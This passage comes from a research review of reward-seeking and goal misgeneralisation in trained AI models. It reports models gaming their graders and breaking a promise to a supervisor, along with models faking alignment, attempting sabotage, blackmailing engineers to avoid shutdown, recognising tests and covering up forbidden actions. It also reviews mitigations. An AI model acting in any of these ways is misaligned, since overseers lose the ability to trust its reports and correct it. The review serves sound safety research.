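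Each test therefore uses two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers style *f* and users prefer the alternative, and the other learns the reverse. If the first copy uses *f* at a rate *R*₁ and the second at a rate *R*₂, the measure is

Δ = ln(*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂))

A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Using log odds keeps the measure informative when a model already uses one style almost all the time.

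### What happened during o3's training

The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, for example between users and OpenAI's leadership, the average Δ changed comparatively little. More training had therefore made the models more sensitive to the grader in particular, though the strength of the trend varied between sets of tasks.

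In another test, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to a supervisor. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership had opposite preferences about whether honesty or task completion mattered more.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
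|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version was already breaking its promise at a rate close to 87% before the fine-tuning, and it mostly stopped when the fine-tuning taught it that honesty would score well. The early version broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before, probably because both sets made honesty more prominent. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

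Højmark and colleagues matched the number and total length of the documents about each party. To check the method, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each copy had been trained to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had already learned to reward-hack. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

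The method assumes that the model's own concept of its grader matches the one in the documents. The researchers expect this because they consider the grader, the user and the developer "natural abstractions" that any capable model has good reason to represent. If the concepts don't match, a small Δ may only mean that the documents changed the wrong one. The models also often failed to recall the new beliefs in some environments, and the researchers can't rule out that something else about the documents favoured one party. Their results cover coding tasks and unfinished versions of o3, so they don't show how the released model behaves in ordinary conversation.

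The effect may not be general either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. This was a small project for a training course, and Olmo's training history differs from o3's, but the result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

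Tests designed to bring out reward-seeking provide other evidence that doesn't depend on invented documents. In these tests, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in their written reasoning in 30% to 32% of runs and tailored their final action to it in 39% to 42%. In one hand-picked case, the user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model ignored the request.

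Models may also take the grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic steered the internal activity away from the model's representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This intervention is better evidence than a probe that the model was using the representation.

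### Why variety might favour the grader

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) tries to explain such trends. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

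A simple case shows how a training pressure works. Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers come from reward-seeking, and that these earn *d* more reward on average than the rest. In an idealised learner that makes each answer more probable in proportion to how far it beats the average, each step changes *p* by

*η* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*

where *η* is the step size. If reward-seeking answers score no better than the others, *d* is zero and *p* stays where it is. A grader with exploitable mistakes makes *d* positive. So can an unfamiliar task, if working out what will score well is the best approach the model has so far.

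This formula covers a single environment. Variety matters because of what carries over from one environment to the next. Suppose that each training step strengthens the task-specific goal in its own environment by 1 unit, and strengthens reward-seeking in every environment by only 0.01 units, because the model rarely thinks about graders at first. We divide 1,000 steps equally among the environments:

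| Number of environments | Strength of each task-specific goal | Strength of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

Reward-seeking gains the same amount in every row, while each task-specific goal gets less practice from one row to the next. If reward-seeking gains *a* units per step, it catches up at 1/*a* environments, so halving *a* doubles the number of environments required. If *a* and the number of environments are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary where reward-seeking catches up is a straight line. *Physics of RL*, which analyses an earlier and more detailed toy model, also found a nearly straight boundary. Reward-seeking needed more variety to dominate when it was less likely before training, but in the cases studied, it always dominated given enough variety.

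The table assumes that reward-seeking learned on one task carries over fully to all the others. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) summarises the toy model as one where this transfer depends on how similar the tasks are. If only a tenth carries over, the strength of reward-seeking in the last row falls from 10 to about 1, no higher than that of the task-specific goal. The inner-product rule from the section on feature preference has the same implication.

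The calculation would give the same advantage to any other goal that works everywhere, including "do what the developers intend". It explains why training favours general goals over narrow ones, but which general goal the model learns depends on factors such as how easily the model thinks of each and how often the graders are wrong.

### Variety helped the agents in CoinRun

This prediction is compatible with the CoinRun experiments, despite an apparent conflict, because variety plays a different role in each. In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin at random in a small share of levels greatly improved how agents generalised.

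Once the coin was moved, an agent that always ran to the right-hand end failed some levels. No new environment can make pleasing the grader fail to earn reward, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues' α, the share of training levels that distinguish a proxy from the goal, stays at zero for this proxy. Højmark and colleagues likewise argue that the usual remedy for proxies does not work here, because a model that correctly predicts its grader gets a high reward and training has nothing to penalise.

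The CoinRun agents also had fewer alternatives. They presumably had no concept of a grader, so once "run right" stopped working, looking for the coin was the obvious general strategy left. Language models, however, learn about tests, graders and reinforcement learning in pretraining. Adding environments could at first improve such a model by moving it away from narrow shortcuts. But it could then learn to pursue either the intended goal or reward, and adding more environments of the same kind can't determine which.

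The o3 results don't test the prediction about variety directly. The later versions had received more training, and the experiment didn't vary the range of tasks while holding the amount of training constant.

### What spreads from reward hacking

A model that learns to exploit a flawed grader can also start to misbehave in situations quite unlike its training tasks. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to reward-hack while training on coding tasks. Some later pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users or attempted sabotage. This resembles the emergent misalignment in the previous section, although here the misbehaviour came from exploiting rewards meant for good work.

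It is unclear which feature these models generalised along. Højmark and colleagues interpret the result as models coming to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the real task. Their test partly supports this, since the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward-hack was far more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. But reward-seeking can't easily explain sabotage that no grader rewards. A broader feature, such as "disregard what the developers want" or the persona of someone who cheats, would explain it better. A model could easily learn both reward-seeking and a broader feature, because reward hacking is an example of each.

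Inoculation prompting is a proposed way to change which of these the model learns. Developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that using it counts as following instructions. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial solution. Puria objects that nobody can yet check whether it works as intended, since it might still strengthen reward-seeking and only tie it to particular contexts.

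### "Reward is not the optimization target"

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay that we shouldn't expect reinforcement learning to produce agents that mainly value reward. On Turner's account, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an example based on the essay, in which a robot has learned something like "if there's trash near the centre of my view, grab it". Rewards for tidying up can strengthen this rule even though the robot has no concept of reward. After training, the robot would keep grabbing trash without further rewards.

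The argument is right that a high reward doesn't show that a model wants reward. CoinRun agents, for example, earned high reward by running to the right. Højmark and colleagues accept this, and call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader.

However, Turner's mechanism doesn't exclude reward-seeking. "Work out what the grader will reward, then do that" is also a computation, and if a model uses it to produce a successful answer, reward will strengthen it like any other. Unlike a robot that knows only about trash, a language model can run this computation, sometimes in plain English. Whether training strengthens it enough to matter is an empirical question. It apparently did in o3, so Turner's conclusion now looks too strong as a general forecast about language models. The effect was not found in Olmo 3, which suggests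 that his account may still describe some models well.

Even the o3 results don't show that any model values reward for its own sake. A model may seek the grader's approval only to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to its weights, and Højmark and colleagues' measure deliberately covers both motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. Whether a model wants approval for itself or as a means matters when no grader is present, because a model that wants only approval then has no clear target, while one that was protecting another goal no longer has a reason to hide that goal.

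## What makes a model generalise along the intended feature?

Reward-seeking is hard to train away because it never earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. Most other proxies do earn less in some cases, so developers can discourage them by adding those cases to training. CoinRun agents learned to look for the coin once a small share of their training levels had it out of place. Retraining an image network's last layer on examples that separate two features works on the same principle, but both methods require someone to know which features to separate.

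*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in training that Anthropic found only after its models had failed. Nearly all the environments meant to make the Claude 4 models harmless were conversations in which the model had no tools, such as access to email. That training fit both "behave well in conversation" and "behave well". In fictional tests where the models worked as agents with tools, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. The researchers later added tool definitions and more varied instructions to some of the training conversations. Although the tools were useless for the users' requests, a model trained on this mixture improved somewhat faster on the agent tests.

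### Searching for the worst cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use minimax regret training, which doesn't require anyone to name the proxy. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible score there minus the agent's own score. Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels, whereas minimax regret training is designed to minimise the agent's largest regret across levels. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those.

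Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner of its maze, and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels. If the best possible score in those levels is 0.9 and the mouse scores 0, its average regret across all levels is only 0.009, so ordinary training may never correct the behaviour. But its regret in each of those levels is 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing them until the mouse goes for the cheese.

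Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if the training is good enough. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum falls at most ε short of the best score in any level, and therefore at most ε short on average in deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets and however rare they were in training. (If the agent can't see everything, the bound also includes the regret that no policy could avoid.) An adversary that looked for low scores instead of high regret could end up choosing mazes in which no agent can do well.

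In the experiments, one adversary stored the high-regret levels it found, and a more advanced one also edited them at random. In the corner maze, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to have the cheese elsewhere, while every regret-based method worked with 1%. When the advanced adversary could calculate the best possible score exactly, it worked in all three environments for every non-zero share the researchers tried, down to 0.001%. In a further test where its edits could create levels that separated the goal from the proxy, it prevented misgeneralisation even when the original training set contained no such levels.

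Developers usually can't calculate the best possible score in a level, so they estimate it from the highest score the agent has achieved there. With this estimate, the advanced adversary did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. An agent rarely gets a high score by luck in a level with many keys and few chests, so the estimate is too low and the agent's regret seems small.

The proof also assumes that the adversary can reach the levels where the proxy fails, and that the reward is correct there. An agent that gets the highest possible reward has no regret, even where that reward is wrong, so the method can't remove reward-seeking.

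### Keeping several candidate goals

Another approach is to learn several goals that fit the training data and choose between them later. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this on the CoinRun problem in their paper *CoinRun*. After ordinary training, their agent recorded the first 50 steps of play, without receiving any reward, in each of 50 levels where the coin had moved. A proprietary algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end.

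| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Trained further on the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Trained further on the candidate that matched the coin | 71.7% |

For the last agent, a person had to look at one typical image for each candidate and pick the right one. This agent turned back for a coin it had passed, whereas the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall. This agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how well an agent trained on the true reward would do in the same levels, so we can't tell how many of those misses were due to obstacles.

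The method didn't need rewards from the new situation, but it did need levels from it, because the two candidates never disagree in the original levels. A single choice was enough only because there were two candidates. When four features always occur together, 16,384 rules fit, and a person would have to answer at least 14 yes-or-no questions to pick one.

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 both to suggest cases missing from training and to judge the agent's behaviour in them. They paused a maze agent's training two thirds of the way through, showed GPT-4 some of its routes, and asked how it might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its usual location. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, asked GPT-4 to choose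 between two routes, and trained a reward model on 1,800 such comparisons. The agent finished training in the original mazes with this new reward.

The agent did better than an ordinary one for seven sizes of the region where the cheese appeared during training, and about equally well for three. It did no better when the cheese was always in the same corner. An agent that goes to that corner then reaches the cheese every time, so even a perfect reward wouldn't penalise it.

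GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes, but it correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77% of cases. That is promising for supervising tasks the supervisor can't do, although guessing would have given 50%. GPT-4 also listed other possible weaknesses, such as moving walls and fake cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory followed up only the one about location, which they already knew to be the problem. Someone without that knowledge would have to test the whole list.

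### Making networks learn more features

A developer can choose the intended feature only if the network has learned it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tries to make networks learn features they would otherwise ignore. One test uses pictures that join a handwritten 0 to a car, or a handwritten 1 to a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label, but ordinary networks use only the digit.

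Yunis trained a network on pictures that each contained a digit and a vehicle, then found the three directions in which each of its weight matrices acts most strongly. Yunis then trained a new network from scratch on the same pictures without letting it use those directions, and repeated this for many rounds, blocking three more directions each time. In early rounds, swapping the digits made the network wrong nearly every time, and swapping the vehicles made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors more than 60% of the time. Training with the Muon optimiser instead of blocking directions did not make a network use the vehicles.

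Blocking directions barely helped with larger image networks. Yunis trained ensembles of networks on one set of photographs, then fitted a simple classifier to their combined representations of a second set. Ensembles whose networks differed only in their random starting weights reached 29.8% accuracy, and those trained with blocked directions reached 30.4%. The later networks seem to have relearned the same features with their weights rearranged. Penalising each network for having representations similar to an earlier one's, as measured by CKA, raised accuracy to 35.7%.

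In small language models, none of Yunis's variants clearly beat the random ensembles. The CKA penalty made the models' internal activity less similar, but their prediction errors still pushed the weights in similar directions, which suggests that the models satisfied the penalty without learning anything different. Even the successful cases solve only part of the problem, because the digit-and-vehicle pictures don't show which half the developers care about.

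### Explaining the right answer

With language models, developers can also change what the training answers say. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and evaluating it on honeypots, fictional scenarios that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. The three tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned in honeypots |
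|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar honeypots | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first dataset helped surprisingly little, given that every example showed a model declining a very similar temptation. But a model can decline for many reasons, and in some examples it just ignored the opportunity. An answer that explains why sabotage would be dishonest contains the feature that the choice should depend on, so the model has to produce that feature to match the answer. This is only a plausible explanation, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

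In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma. For example, someone who protects a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act with less human approval. A model can't learn to give good advice on this by learning to recognise honeypots. As the final step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Leaving out this step raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 19%, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The honeypot answers apparently didn't go through the same rewriting, so we can't attribute the whole difference between 3 million and 85 million tokens to the change in subject matter.

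The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour than the honeypots. Training on honeypots lowered the rate of misbehaviour on honeypots but didn't improve the assessment score as much. The released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

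### Documents about good and bad AIs

Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of AIs, including AIs in science fiction. They therefore trained models on invented documents before any chat training. Some were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discussed Claude's constitution. Others were stories in which AIs behave well and the narration explains their reasons. Training on a large set of both kinds cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness.

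OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, had a less encouraging result. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose an aligned action, another on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose a misaligned action, and the third on neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

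On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions from a safety textbook, which were slightly further from the documents. The two document-trained versions scored about the same on five of seven more realistic chat tests. The version trained on documents about good AIs did better on blackmail, but the one trained on documents about bad AIs did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

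The two projects differed in several ways:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the documents | Claude's constitution, and AIs that follow it | AIs choosing between two actions in a scenario |
| Largest amount | Over 300 million tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| Later training | Chat data, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Reasoning tasks without safety training |
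| Version with bad AIs | No | Yes |

The results seem most likely to differ because of how the documents related to the model and its later training. Anthropic's documents described the character that the model would later play, and the later training rewarded behaviour that fitted the description. OpenAI's documents were about other AIs, and solving mathematics problems gave the model no reason to behave like them. The amount of text can't explain the difference, and including reasons probably can't explain it alone, because OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had avoided the other action. However, neither project varied these factors one at a time.

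The results also conflict less than they seem to. Documents about good AIs helped in both projects on blackmail, the clearest test they share. But in OpenAI's chat tests, documents about *bad* AIs also left the model at least as well aligned as no documents. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may make the topic more prominent to a model, or make the model better at recognising tests. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a version on documents about bad AIs, so they can't show how much of their improvement came from the documents' descriptions of good behaviour.

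Later experience at Anthropic was also mixed. In the December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

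### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

When developers can't remove bad examples from the training data, they can use inoculation prompting, which the previous section described for reward hacking. They add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of two papers with that title, recommends testing several instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that best produces the unwanted behaviour.

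A small calculation shows why that should help. Suppose a learner's tendency to cheat is *w*₁ + *w*₂ × asked, where "asked" is 1 if the prompt requests cheating and 0 otherwise. Every training answer cheats, so the target is 1. With ordinary prompts, *w*₁ rises from 0 to 1 and the learner always cheats. Now suppose every training prompt requests cheating, and the learner already obeys such requests with strength *s*. Then *w*₂ starts at *s*, and the two weights share the remaining 1 − *s* equally. Without a request, the learner's tendency to cheat ends at

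*w*₁ = (1 − *s*) / 2

This is 0.4 if *s* is 0.2, but only 0.05 if *s* is 0.9. In the second case, the request already explains most of the cheating, so little is left to learn. Brown and Young's maze agents showed the same blocking effect.

Models may refuse an inoculation prompt's request to behave badly. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many inoculation prompts failed to produce either bad medical advice or broader misalignment before fine-tuning. The best of ten rephrasings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". Small changes in wording can also matter. The other paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that, for insecure code, prompts that mentioned "malice" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment, while those that mentioned being "evil" were somewhat less effective.

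The unwanted behaviour also remains in the model. In the calculation with *s* = 0.9, *w*₂ ends at 0.95, so a prompt that counts as half a request gives a tendency of about 0.53. Models trained on insecure code with inoculation still gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You write secure code", which presumably resembles the training prompts because it is also about code security.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow this trigger by requesting the unwanted behaviour only in examples that contain it. Clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or instructions against the behaviour, which should teach the model that other prompts are not requests to misbehave. This requires developers to tell clean examples from bad ones, which they often can't do.

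### Has the goal changed?

A model can score well on a test for reasons unrelated to its goals. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it had recognised them as tests. It had trained on tens of thousands of synthetic honeypot scenarios, which could have taught it to avoid blackmailing people, but also to recognise honeypots.

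Tests unlike the training data help to separate these possibilities, so the advice data's wider improvement matters more than its honeypot score. But a model that recognises tests in general could pass those too. Researchers can also suppress the model's internal representation of being in a test and check whether it then misbehaves. If it does, the training mainly changed its behaviour in tests. If it still behaves well, the evidence for a real change is stronger, although the intervention may have missed a second copy of the information. Højmark and colleagues' method could provide a further check, because a model that has adopted its developers' goal should keep pursuing it after learning that its grader prefers something else.

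A simpler approach is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as making the square red when the agent should respond only to shape. Kutasov and colleagues varied the AI's name in a research-sabotage honeypot. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the name wasn't Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on playing that character. Their new training didn't fully solve this, as models still gave different answers when asked what they themselves think and what Claude thinks. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap.
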